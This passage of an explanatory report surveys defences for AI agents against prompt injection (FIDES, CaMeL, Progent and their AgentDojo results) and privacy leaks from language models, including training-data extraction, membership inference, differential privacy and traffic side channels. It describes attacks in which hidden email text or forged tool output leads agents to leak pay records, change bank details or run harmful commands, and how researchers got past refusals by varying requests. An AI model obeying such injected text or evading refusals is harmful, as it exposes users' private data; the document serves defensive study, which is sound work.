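| The fooled model searches for Ana's pay record | No | Ana and the personnel department | The search is allowed, because Ana may see her own record |
| The model calls the messaging tool to send the record to the stranger | No | Ana and the personnel department | Both rules block the message |
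| The model writes a summary for Ana | No | Ana and the personnel department | The summary passes, because Ana may read everything in it and showing it to her is not a consequential action |

The monitor did not have to recognise the attack. It would have blocked the same message if the newsletter had been harmless and the model had made a mistake.

The two rules also cover different attacks. The reader rule would let through the newsletter's message to Ben about a new bank account, as would a permission check on recipients, but the trust rule blocks it. If a company used only the trust rule, Ana could tell her assistant to send her pay record to her bank. Costa and colleagues consider that acceptable because, in a session with no untrusted content, the request can only have come from Ana or from a model error.

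A single label for the whole session blocks many legitimate tasks. After one outside email, Ana's assistant could no longer send anything, even a message she dictated. In tests by Costa and colleagues, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 93.3% of its tasks in a simulated team chat without the rules and 20.0% with them. On banking tasks, the rate fell from 98.8% to 37.5%.

### Keeping the email away from the planner

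FIDES avoids much of this loss by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to summarise her three latest emails and send the summary to Ben:

1. The planning model, which has seen only trusted text, calls the mail tool.
2. The software stores the subjects and bodies of the emails and shows the planner only a name for each, such as "email 1, body". The session therefore stays trusted.
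3. The planner sends the stored text to a second model, which has no tools, and asks for a summary. The software stores the summary under another name and labels it untrusted.
4. The planner calls the messaging tool with Ben as the recipient and the name of the summary as the message. The software checks the call and inserts the text.

The hidden paragraph may still fool the second model, which might write a false or empty summary. But the paragraph cannot change the recipient or call a tool, because the planner made those choices without seeing any email. For dangerous actions, the company can also require the content to be trusted.

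Some tasks depend on what an email contains. If Ana asks the assistant to add any meeting request to her calendar, the planner has to know whether there is one. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to "yes" or "no", and the company can decide that such a short answer does not lower trust. The stranger then cannot use the answer to pass an instruction to the planner. At most, he can cause a false "yes", which may put an unwanted appointment in Ana's calendar.

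CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, separates planning from reading more strictly. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. An interpreter runs the program, and a second model, which has no tools, extracts facts from untrusted text. Untrusted text, such as an email, can therefore change the values in the program but not its steps. The interpreter also tags each value with its origin and permitted readers, and checks the tags before each tool call.

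### Rules written for each request

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that checks the name and arguments of every tool call against a list of rules. The monitor does not track where data came from. When Ana asks what came in overnight, a language model turns her request into a policy that allows only reading her mail. If the newsletter then makes the assistant call the messaging tool, no rule allows the call. The monitor blocks it and returns an error message, and the assistant can still finish the summary.

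The policy sometimes has to change during a task. If Ana types "do what Ben's email about the training form asks", nobody knows at the start which tools the assistant will need. Progent handles the task roughly like this:

1. The first policy allows only a search for Ben's email.
2. The email asks Ana to send the form to a colleague in her team. The language model proposes new rules that allow opening the form and sending a message.
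3. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together, checks whether the new policy would permit any call that the old one forbade. It would, so the change needs approval.
4. The assistant looks up the colleague's address, and the language model proposes to allow messages to that address only. The solver finds that this permits nothing new, so the change takes effect automatically.

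In symbols, if $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows, the policies between two approvals satisfy

$$A(P_0) \supseteq A(P_1) \supseteq A(P_2) \supseteq \dots$$

An attacker may fool the model that writes the rules into widening the policy, but the solver flags the wider policy, which then needs approval. The protection therefore depends on how the company handles approvals. It can have a person review each request, refuse all requests automatically, or accept them all automatically. Automatic acceptance removes most of the protection that the solver adds.

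### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent does a harmless task while an attacker tries to redirect it. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced it with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases, each pairing a user task with an attacker's goal. Later versions contain over 900 such pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). The tasks come from office work, banking, travel booking and team chat, and the attacker's text appears inside realistic material such as an email. After each run, a program checks the state of the simulated world, for example whether money has moved, so no language model has to judge the outcome.

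On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate, the share of runs in which the attacker achieved their goal, from 39.9% to 1.0%. The agent and the policy writer both used GPT-4o, and the agent's ability to finish its tasks stayed about the same. Shi and colleagues had the system accept every proposed policy expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. Most of the protection came from the first policy, which the model writes before it sees any outside text. With that policy fixed for the whole task, the rate was 2.5%. When a person reviewed the policies, the rate fell to 0%, and only 6% of policy changes needed approval.

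Progent also adds protection to models that already resist injection well. Attacks on an agent using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 6.8% of runs without Progent and 0.5% with it. The effects of outside rules and training therefore seem to add up, at least against the attacks in this benchmark.

An agent protected by CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Narisetty and colleagues report that no attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. FIDES also stopped every attack when its rules were active, while 152 attacks succeeded against the same agent without a defence.

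| System | What it tracks | Who writes the policy | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | The origin and permitted readers of every value | Developers write rules for the tools, and a model writes the plan from the user's request | 77% of tasks solved instead of 84%, with about 2.8 times as many tokens going into the model and 2.7 times as many coming out |
| FIDES | The trust level and permitted readers of the session and of stored data | Developers write rules for the tools and label the data sources | With GPT-4o, about 50% of tasks completed instead of 84%, averaged over the four areas |
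| Progent | Tool names and arguments | A language model writes it from the user's request, and a solver checks later changes | Little loss of usefulness with GPT-4o, but a large loss with a small model |

The systems also differ in how much existing software a company must replace. CaMeL needs its own interpreter and FIDES its own planner, but Progent can run as a separate program between an existing agent and its tools, which makes it the easiest to add to the company's assistant. However, tools built into the agent bypass the separate program, so the monitor is no longer always invoked. Developers who can change the agent's code can fix this by adding a few lines.

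The percentages in the table are not a fair ranking. CaMeL's figure comes from OpenAI's o3, a stronger model than GPT-4o, and FIDES also improved with a stronger model. The researchers also changed the scoring. Shi and colleagues left out two travel attacks that only recommend a different hotel, and they and Costa's team both found that the benchmark had counted some blocked attacks as successes.

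### An adaptive test of Progent

AgentDojo's standard attacks are older than the defences, so they weren't designed to get around Progent. Earlier defences based on training or detection also scored well on fixed attacks but then failed against attackers who adapted. Shi and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on their own system and found that attacks succeeded only slightly more often. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe published an outside test.

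The study's attack targeted the one part of Progent that an email can fool, the model that proposes policy changes. The injected text presented the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already authorised, so that the model would add it to the allowed calls. Progent ran in its default configuration. The agent and the model proposing policy changes both used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model whose weights anyone can download. The figures below are attack success rates over three runs of the whole study.

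| Area | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Team chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the attacks, but the test was not hard. Narisetty and colleagues used only eight user tasks from each area, and they left out travel because the small model got stuck in long loops. The office tasks added nothing to the comparison, since the model ignored the injected instructions there even without a defence. The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, probably because its milder wording was less likely to make the agent act. Its low success rate may therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. The study did not include computer-optimised attacks, or attacks that reach their goal using only calls the policy already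 allows.

In the test, Progent also reduced the share of tasks that the agent finished under standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. The results with GPT-4o suggest that a company with a better model would probably lose less.

### Wrong labels

A label-based monitor applies its rules correctly to the labels it has, even if those labels are wrong. All these systems treat the user's request as trusted, so if Ana copies a paragraph from a web page into it, the monitor treats the paragraph as Ana's words. Ben could make a similar mistake by pasting text from a job applicant's email into a personnel record that the company has labelled as trusted.

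Labels for secrecy can be wrong too. FIDES uses an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, although someone may have forwarded it to others since. Narisetty and colleagues also warn that the released version of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted, so forgetting to label one source can undo the protection. A company can avoid that by treating unlabelled data as untrusted, but then every source it forgets to label blocks legitimate work.

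The perfect score on AgentDojo does not measure any of this. Costa and colleagues labelled a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels already covered every place an attack could appear. That is a reasonable way to test the enforcement, but a real company has to guess where attacks will appear.

The same difficulty affects systems that enforce a policy in other ways. *Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) uses diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in several rounds instead of writing it token by token. In each round, software adjusts the parts of a tool call that the policy restricts, for example by replacing a forbidden recipient with a permitted one. With correct policies for every task, attacks succeeded in 0% of cases, even when attackers had adapted them to the defence. When a language model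 chose the policies, the result depended on how well it chose.

### Leaks through the choice of action

The rules on readers control what a message contains, but an observer can also learn from whether the assistant sends a message. Suppose the company allows its assistant to open public web pages at any time, because their addresses contain no secret. A hidden instruction could tell the assistant to open one page on the stranger's website if Ana earns more than €50,000 and another if she earns less. Neither address includes her salary, but the stranger sees which page the assistant opened and learns whether she earns more or less than €50,000. Ten such choices can distinguish 1,024 salary bands.

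Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES does not stop leaks of this kind. A strict guarantee would forbid every action an outsider can observe once the assistant has read a secret, which would leave it able to do few useful tasks. They accept the smaller leak, as designers of web browsers and phone security tools have done.

Hiding untrusted text from the planner makes the attack harder, since the instruction never reaches the model that chooses the pages, but some channels for leaking data remain. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two against their own system, one of which used errors that an attacker could deliberately trigger. They also discussed leaks through timing, which their design reduces. These channels carry little data at a time, so they are poorly suited to stealing a salary list but may be enough to steal a single password.

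### False data without an instruction

An attacker can also mislead an assistant without telling it to do anything. Suppose Ana emails Ben that she has changed banks, and Ben asks his assistant to update her account details from that email. A stranger has also sent Ben a message that imitates how the mail tool displays emails. The model reads this message as two emails, the second from Ana, and takes the account number from there. The assistant then uses the right tool on the right record, as Ben asked, but enters the stranger's account number, so payments meant for Ana go to the stranger.

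Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this agent data injection in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. It works because models recognise the boundaries between pieces of data only approximately. A conventional program would reject an inexact imitation of a boundary, but a model may accept it, even after the mail tool has marked the suspicious characters as plain text, the standard protection in ordinary software.

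In their tests on six models, such forgeries succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases when the data was in JSON, a common format for tool results, and in 33.3% to 100% when it described the parts of a web page. Against agents with recent defences, injected instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases, but false data succeeded in up to 50.0%. The attacks also worked on products. A forged page element made browser agents, including Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, click where the attacker wanted, and a comment that appeared to come from a project's maintainer led programming agents to run harmful commands. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the reports.

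Progent offers little protection in the bank account example, because Ben's request allows a change to Ana's account and the rules probably do not contain the correct number. FIDES should do better if the company labels each part of an email separately. The software then records that the account number came from the body of a stranger's message, no matter how the model treats the number, and a rule that bank details must come from trusted data would block the change. But the label will not help if the company lets the assistant take bank details from any email.

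Other attacks also stay within the rules. A supplier's web page might persuade an assistant to recommend its product over a better one, which is a permitted choice. An email might make the assistant leave a complaint out of a summary for Ana, which the monitor is supposed to allow. CaMeL and Progent both exclude attacks that only change text from their scope. A reader may still act on that text, so Ben can end up with false information even if the monitor protects every tool call.

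### Lost usefulness

Rules enforced outside the model cause the most trouble when the user wants an email to determine what the assistant does. If Ben asks his assistant to read an invoice and pay it, the amount and account number come from outside the company but have to control the payment. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by how much their steps depend on what the agent reads. This kind made up 5% of the office tasks, about 43% of the team chat tasks and 44% of the banking tasks.

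Many of the failures in the banking tests were intentional, because the task asked the agent to follow instructions in a file and the monitor blocked it. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o mixed up the names of stored texts or read an untrusted list that it did not need. Better models make fewer of these errors. With the rules active, FIDES completed 41% of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with OpenAI's o1.

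If a task remains blocked, the monitor can request Ben's approval, but it cannot verify whether the invoice is genuine. Requiring approval only when untrusted data affects a payment would at least produce fewer requests than requiring it for every payment.

### Sandboxes and network rules

A monitor on tool calls works best when each tool does one clear thing, such as sending a message. Programming agents often have a tool that runs any command, and no short list of rules can cover everything a command might do. Developers therefore run these agents in a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the operating system controls which files, programs and network addresses they can reach. If a web page makes the agent try to read Ben's private files, which are outside the sandbox, the operating system blocks the attempt. These limits apply to every program the agent starts, and the agent cannot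 turn them off if the sandbox is set up properly.

The operating system is less able to protect files that an agent has to change itself. Many agents store notes, instructions and settings that shape their later work. Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, studied 23 kinds of harmful change to these files. A fooled assistant might save a false note that Ana's payroll contact has a new address. The operating system cannot distinguish this from a legitimate note, because the same program writes to the same file in the same way.

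Chen and colleagues found that blocking rules either left other ways to make the change or also stopped legitimate updates. Detection methods that caught many attacks also wrongly flagged a substantial part of normal work. Backups that the agent could not touch restored every damaged file, but someone had to know which copy was from before the attack. Labels could help if the software stored them with each note. Without them, the stranger's text would enter the next session as the assistant's own memory, and the software would treat that session as trusted from the start.

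Network rules control where an agent may send data. In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) propose denying all outgoing traffic by default and giving each task temporary permission to send particular kinds of data to particular destinations. A checkpoint next to each agent would allow, redact or refuse every request, or ask the user. The company would keep the policy on a system that no agent can reach. This would stop Ana's assistant from sending a message to an unknown server even if a developer had forgotten to put a rule on one of its tools. Tran and colleagues describe the design as a starting point for research.

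A list of approved destinations cannot prevent an attacker from misusing one of them, as the EchoLeak attack did with a Microsoft service. Ana's assistant may also need to contact a travel agency, which should receive her dates but not her sick notes. Tran and colleagues want the checkpoint to judge such cases by context, using fixed rules where they suffice and a model otherwise. When a model decides, it is again reading text that an attacker may have influenced.

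## Private data that models and their services leak

A monitor can stop Ana's assistant from sending her pay record to a stranger, but it checks only what the assistant does with its tools. Private information can also leak without anyone hijacking the assistant. The model's ordinary answers can include private information it memorised during training, and the service's response times and the size of its encrypted messages reveal something about a conversation.

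### Why models memorise text

A model can learn to predict most of its training text from general patterns, such as grammar or the usual way to end a business letter. But if an email in the training data contains someone's phone number, no general pattern predicts the digits, so the model can only predict them well by storing them in its weights. Rare details are therefore at particular risk of being memorized, and they are often the ones that identify a person.

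Larger models can store more such details, and each extra copy of a text in the training data adjusts the weights further towards reproducing it. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that, in earlier research, memorisation rises consistently with model size and repetition. It also cites a finding that, among similar languages, models memorise more in those with less training text.

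*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model was fine-tuned on data that contained personal details. How often a detail appeared was a poor predictor of whether the model would reveal it, while the language of the text made a clear difference. The model had only about a billion weights, so the result is weak evidence about the pre-training of large models. But a company should not assume that a personnel record is safe because it occurs only once in the fine-tuning data.

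### Getting the text back out

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction. A model has memorised a text if its weights encode it, and someone has extracted the text if the model outputs it. A failed extraction does not prove that the text is absent from the weights, because another attack might succeed.

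Researchers usually test for extraction by giving the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage and checking whether it produces the next 50 exactly. The continuation has to be this long, about 37 words, to rule out coincidence. A model that predicts each token of ordinary prose correctly half the time would get five in a row right about once in 32 attempts, but 50 in a row only about once in a quadrillion.

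Nicholas Carlini and colleagues first showed in 2021 that a language model can output its training text when prompted. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues found a repetitive request that made ChatGPT abandon the conversation and output training data, as Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recount in *Extracting books from production language models*. Chatbots had seemed safer because developers train them to converse instead of continuing a text. The longest passage ChatGPT output had over 4,000 characters. Nasr's group did not know what OpenAI had trained the model on, so they counted a passage only if at least 50 tokens matched a large collection of text that the model had probably seen.

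That rule does not work for a phone number, which is too short. A model completing a phrase such as "please send an email to" will nearly always produce text that looks like an address, even if nobody has that address. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) therefore counts only details that also appear in the training data. The researchers prompted GPT-J-6B, an older open model, 5,000 times with a blank email header. On average, its answers contained 374 different addresses from the emails of the energy company Enron, which were in its training data.

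Another safeguard is to run the same attack on text the model has never seen. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) reports this comparison for a model fine-tuned on some of the Enron emails. The strongest version of the attack extracted 6.33% of the email addresses in messages from the training data and 0.11% of those in other messages, so almost all of the leak came from memorization. A leak of 6% of a company's address book would still be a serious breach.

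### Whole books from commercial models

Books are useful for research on extraction because anyone can buy a copy and check the result. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested models with downloadable weights. Meta's Llama 3 models had memorised some books about ten times as thoroughly as the researchers had estimated in the worst case, and one short passage was enough to make a model reproduce a whole book.

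Ahmed and colleagues tried the same on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent random variations of the request until one worked. Once a model complied, they repeatedly asked it for more text without supplying any more of the book. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The results for the first Harry Potter novel were as follows.

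| Model | Variations needed | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |

These figures are not a ranking of the models, because Ahmed and colleagues chose different settings for each and reported the run that recovered the most. Most of the other attempts recovered at most 10% of a book. GPT-4.1 often refused after the first chapter, although a more persistent method extracted more text. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and the attack failed from the start.

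Developers have since replaced these models, but the results still show that refusals and output filters did not prevent extraction in products that millions of people used. The results probably overstate the risk for private documents, because a text like Carla's sick note might occur only once, while Harry Potter is copied and quoted all over the internet.

### A dispute about fine-tuning

Many developers let customers fine-tune their models, which may weaken the training that makes a model refuse. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full passages. They gave the models summaries of passages from 81 other books and collected 100 answers to each summary. The models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. Models fine-tuned only on novels by Haruki Murakami reproduced text by more than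 30 unrelated authors, in one case over 460 words in a row.

Cooper, who worked on both of the other book studies, disputes that figure. Liu and colleagues counted every run of at least five words that matched the book and pooled the matches from all the answers. Five words can match by chance. A summary also supplies names, events and their order, so a good model may reproduce the author's wording without having memorised it. Cooper argues that Liu and colleagues should have run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, which would have shown how many matches occur without memorisation.

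The breakdown of matches by length in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* supports much of this criticism. In the tests across authors, the matches covered 48.5% of an average book, but 76.6% of the covered words came from runs of five to nine words. Only 5.6% came from runs of 50 words or more, which amounts to less than 3% of the average book. Runs of that length covered far more of some books, including 68.9% of the children's novel *Coraline* for GPT-4o. Fine-tuning can therefore make models reproduce long passages of some well-known books, but the study does not establish that they can reproduce nearly all of a typical one.

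Cooper also estimates that the answers from GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500, and the attacker needs the book to write the summaries, so the method is a poor way to pirate a novel. The cost matters less for private data, such as a company's personnel files, because it is not for sale.

### Finding out whether a record was in the training data

In membership inference, an attacker tries to work out whether a given record was in a model's training data. Suppose the company fine-tunes a model on its letters to employees who have broken the rules. The letters follow a template, so Ana could write one with Carla's name in it. If she could tell that the model had been trained on that letter, she would know that the company had disciplined Carla.

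*Win-k* (2025) describes the simplest attack, which uses the loss, the measure of a model's errors that developers use in training. A model usually has a lower loss on text from its training data, so the attacker guesses that a text was in that data if its loss is below some threshold. But a standard phrase has a low loss in any model, and an unusual one has a high loss even if it was in the training data. A stronger method trains many comparison models, some with the record and some without, to find out how hard the record is to predict in general. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that this method remains the gold standard where accuracy matters, but that it takes hundreds of extra models, which is impractical for large language models.

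An attack's average accuracy says little about the danger. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 people have a letter in the training data.

| Attack | Members it detects | Non-members it wrongly flags | Correct accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% (600 people) | 30% (2,700 people) | 18% |
| B | 5% (50 people) | 0.1% (9 people) | 85% |

Attack A correctly classifies 60% of members and 70% of non-members, an average of 65%, compared with about 52% for attack B. But most of the people A flags are not members, so it reveals little about any one person. Attack B misses nearly all members, but anyone it flags is almost certainly a member. Researchers therefore judge these attacks by the true-positive rate, the share of members detected, at a very low false-positive rate such as 0.1%.

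Even with the right measure, the test data can mislead. If the members are all older documents and the non-members all newer ones, an attack can succeed by looking at dates. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work in which "blind" methods, which never consult the model, did far better than published attacks on the same tests. It proposes using open models whose developers have released both the training data and copies of the model saved during training. Text the model saw before a given copy was saved counts as a member, and text it saw later counts as a non-member. Both come from the same collection, which removes the clues that the blind methods exploit.

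### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, the limit on one record's influence over a trained model, has an exact definition. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of training data that differ only in one record, such as Carla's letter, and let $M$ be the training process, which includes some randomness. The process is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible models,

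$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

If $\varepsilon$ is small, the company would have been about as likely to produce the same model without Carla's letter. The term $\delta$ allows for a very small chance that the limit fails.

The definition limits membership inference. Let $S$ be the set of models that would lead the attacker to say "Carla's letter was in the data". The left side is the true-positive rate, and the probability on the right is the false-positive rate. With $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta$ near zero and 0.1% false positives, the attacker detects at most 2.72 × 0.1%, or about 0.27% of members. Random guessing would detect 0.1%. The limit holds for any method the attacker uses and anything else he knows.

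| $\varepsilon$ | $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Most members an attacker can detect at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No limit |

In the last row, the formula gives more than 100%, so the guarantee no longer limits how well an attack can do at this false-positive rate. Real attacks may still do badly against such a model, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

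### Clipping and noise

Developers achieve differential privacy by changing how the model learns from each batch of training data:

1. The software draws a random batch of $B$ examples.
2. It computes the gradient $g_i$ for each example separately and shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$. This step is known as clipping.
3. It adds the gradients together, adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma C$, and divides by $B$.
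4. It adjusts the weights using this noisy average.

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|_2}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

Clipping keeps any one example, however unusual, from changing the sum by more than $C$. The noise then makes it hard to tell whether a particular example was included. Each step still leaks a little information, so another program adds up the privacy loss over the whole training run to find $\varepsilon$.

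Google used this method to train VaultGemma, an open model with a billion weights and a guarantee of $\varepsilon \le 2$. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), it was then the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. With $\sigma$ at about 0.61, the noise was of the same order as $C$, the largest contribution one example could make. Dividing by a batch of about 518,000 examples reduced the noise in the average to roughly a millionth of $C$, so the model could still learn what many examples had in common. The need for such large batches makes private training expensive.

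Differential privacy also made VaultGemma considerably less useful. The table compares its scores on standard tests with those of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and a similar-sized Google model without differential privacy.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
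| SIQA (everyday social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google's researchers conclude that private training produces models about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. Part of the gap may instead come from VaultGemma's use of Gemma 2's older design and training data. Private training could plausibly explain the large loss on general knowledge, though, because the noise it adds hides facts that appear in only a few documents along with private details.

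VaultGemma leaked no training data that the researchers could detect. They took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each and checked whether its next 50 matched the sample. All earlier Gemma models trained without differential privacy reproduced some of the samples, although newer ones did so less often.

### What one record means

VaultGemma's guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens. If Carla's address occurs in one sequence, the limit for $\varepsilon = 2$ applies. If it occurs in two, the guarantee weakens to $\varepsilon = 4$, and if it occurs in four, to $\varepsilon = 8$, where the limit disappears. Training data often contains repeated documents. The process that assembled VaultGemma's data could select the same document up to seven times, and according to the report, each copy counts as a separate record. A long document is also split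 across several sequences.

A developer who wanted to protect people would therefore have to treat everything about one person as a single record. A company that knows which emails Carla wrote can do this, but a developer using text collected from the whole internet can't, because nobody can list every page that mentions her.

Some developers apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning, which takes less compute. This protects the fine-tuning data but does not erase personal details the model may have memorised in pre-training. The VaultGemma report warns that calling such a model private creates a false sense of security.

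### Checking the guarantee with planted records

The proof covers the method as written, but a programming error could leave out some of the noise without visibly affecting the model. To look for such errors, auditors can generate, say, 10,000 random strings that occur nowhere else and toss a coin for each to decide whether to add it to the training data. After training, they attack the model and measure how well they can tell the added strings from those left out.

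Suppose the developer claims $\varepsilon = 1$. The attack flags 5 of the 5,000 strings left out, which is 0.1%, and 100 of the 5,000 planted ones, which is 2%. If $\delta$ is negligible, the definition implies

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{true-positive rate}}{\text{false-positive rate}} = \ln\frac{0.02}{0.001} \approx 3.0$$

Five false alarms are so few that chance could have affected the result, but even a cautious calculation gives a value of about 2. The claim must be wrong, so the developer should look for a mistake in the code.

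The audit can disprove the guarantee but can't confirm it. If the auditors detect few planted strings, the guarantee may be sound or their attack may be weak. They therefore choose strings that should be as easy to detect as possible. VaultGemma's test with a million samples was less demanding than such an audit, since an attack can detect that a model was trained on a text even when the model can't recite it.

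### Leaks between users of a running service

A running service also handles system prompts, documents and conversations that were never in the training data.

A system prompt is in the context of every conversation, so the model can output it. The developer can instruct the model to keep the prompt secret, but this is weak protection. An output filter that looks for the exact wording misses a translation or a paraphrase. Kiribuchi and colleagues note that system-prompt leakage is common enough to have its own entry in the list of top risks from OWASP, a software security organisation. The reliable remedy is to write the prompt as though outsiders will read it. It should contain no passwords, and the company should use ordinary software to enforce any rule that matters.

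Other users' text should never enter a model's context, but it can leak indirectly if customers share a machine. Providers cache the results of processing the beginning of a request so that later requests with the same beginning run faster. An attacker on the same machine can guess how another customer's request begins, send the guess, and time the answer. If the answer comes unusually quickly, somebody else has recently sent the same words. A provider can prevent this by giving each customer a separate cache, though some requests will then run slower.

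Retrieval systems can also leak private data through embeddings. Many of these systems turn each document into an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents its meaning, and search for vectors close to the question's. A vector that captures meaning well enough for search also carries much of the text, and researchers have trained models to reconstruct text from it. A company may guard embeddings less carefully than documents because the numbers look meaningless to a person, but Ben's personnel index needs the same access rules and encryption as the personnel files.

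### What encrypted traffic reveals

Encryption hides the content of a message on its way through the network, but it does not hide the size. In the kind of encryption that most websites use,

$$\text{size of encrypted message} = \text{size of original message} + \text{constant}$$

Chatbots usually send an answer piece by piece as the model produces it, so someone watching the network can see the length of each piece and the time between pieces. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes several earlier attacks that use this information. In one, a language model turned the sequence of token lengths back into plausible sentences. In another, the total response time revealed the language of a translation, because some languages need more tokens than others. A third exploited a technique that speeds up easy stretches of text, which makes the pace of an answer depend on its content.

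Whisper Leak infers the topic of a question. McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to 28 commercial models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions and trained a classifier to recognise the money-laundering questions from the encrypted traffic alone. The classifier scored above 98% for 17 of the models on a measure that combines the share of its alarms that were correct with the share of target questions it found.

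An internet provider, a government or someone on the same café network could collect this data. Questions about an illness or political protest would be the more worrying targets. If Ana is in a café and asks about her symptoms, the attacker might learn the subject but would not see her words.

Real surveillance would be harder than the experiment, because few people ask about any one topic. McDonald and Bar Or extrapolated their results to a setting with one target question for every 10,000 others and concluded that, for 17 models, an attacker could find 5–20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. Their test set is too small to support such an exact claim. Even if none of the 11,716 unrelated questions had triggered a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as one in 3,900. At that rate, an attacker who found 20% of the target questions would be right in only about 7% of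 alarms. Most of the target questions were also close variants of one another. However, the classifier improved with more data, and an attacker could watch the same person for months.

The study tested three remedies on models that were especially hard to protect:

| Remedy | How it works | Classifier's score before | Classifier's score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | The service adds text of random length to every piece | 97.5% | 92.9% |
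| Batching | The service sends five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Extra messages | The service sends fake pieces at random moments | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Batching worked much better for most other models in the study. Sending extra messages keeps the answer streaming smoothly but doubles or triples the traffic. McDonald and Bar Or judge that random padding probably makes the attack impractical with current methods, though better classifiers could change that. Padding every piece to the same size and sending the pieces at a constant rate would protect much more strongly, but would also slow answers and use far more bandwidth.

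The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. By November, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had introduced fixes, some other providers had declined to, and several had not replied. The company should ask its provider which protection it uses. Turning off piece-by-piece delivery would also remove most of the signal, but the answer's total length and the time it took would still be visible.

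### Comparing the remedies

Suppose Carla's home address and a note about her illness are among the documents the company wants to use for fine-tuning. The easiest time to act is before training. A filter can remove addresses and phone numbers, which have a recognisable form, and deleting duplicate documents lowers the risk from repetition. But a filter may well miss a sentence such as "the only welder on the night shift is having chemotherapy", which identifies Carla to her colleagues without naming her. Google filtered VaultGemma's data for personal information and also used differential privacy, which does not depend on recognising what is private.

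Deletion after training is much harder. The company can remove the documents from the data and train the model again, which is certain to work but expensive for a large model. Cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, adjust the existing weights until the model no longer produces the text. Verifying that the information is gone is difficult, because a model can stop producing text that it still stores. Liu and colleagues found an example in Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta has released in versions from before and after it was trained as a chatbot. The early version reproduced up to 2,680 consecutive words of a book. The chatbot version hardly did so, but fine-tuning it on Murakami's novels brought much of the text back. If the company instead keeps Carla's record in a database and lets the assistant look it up, Ben can delete it in a second.

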